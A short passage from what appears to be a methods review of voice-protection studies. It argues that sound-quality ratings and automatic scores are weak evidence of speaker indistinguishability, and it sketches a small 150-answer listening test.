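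The voice-protection studies put more weight on sound quality. This suits their purpose because a speaker can accept an audible change that leaves the recording pleasant and faithful. But a quality rating doesn't show that listeners recognise the speaker, and an automatic score is even weaker evidence. The strongest tests of indistinguishability, in the studies of singing and noise removal, are inconclusive.

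A better test need not be large. Suppose 50 people each judged three pairs of clips, and the clips came from enough recordings that few people heard the same one. The 150 answers would be nearly independent, and they would be enough to test a masking limit like Shamsaie and Modarressi's against a margin of 60%.
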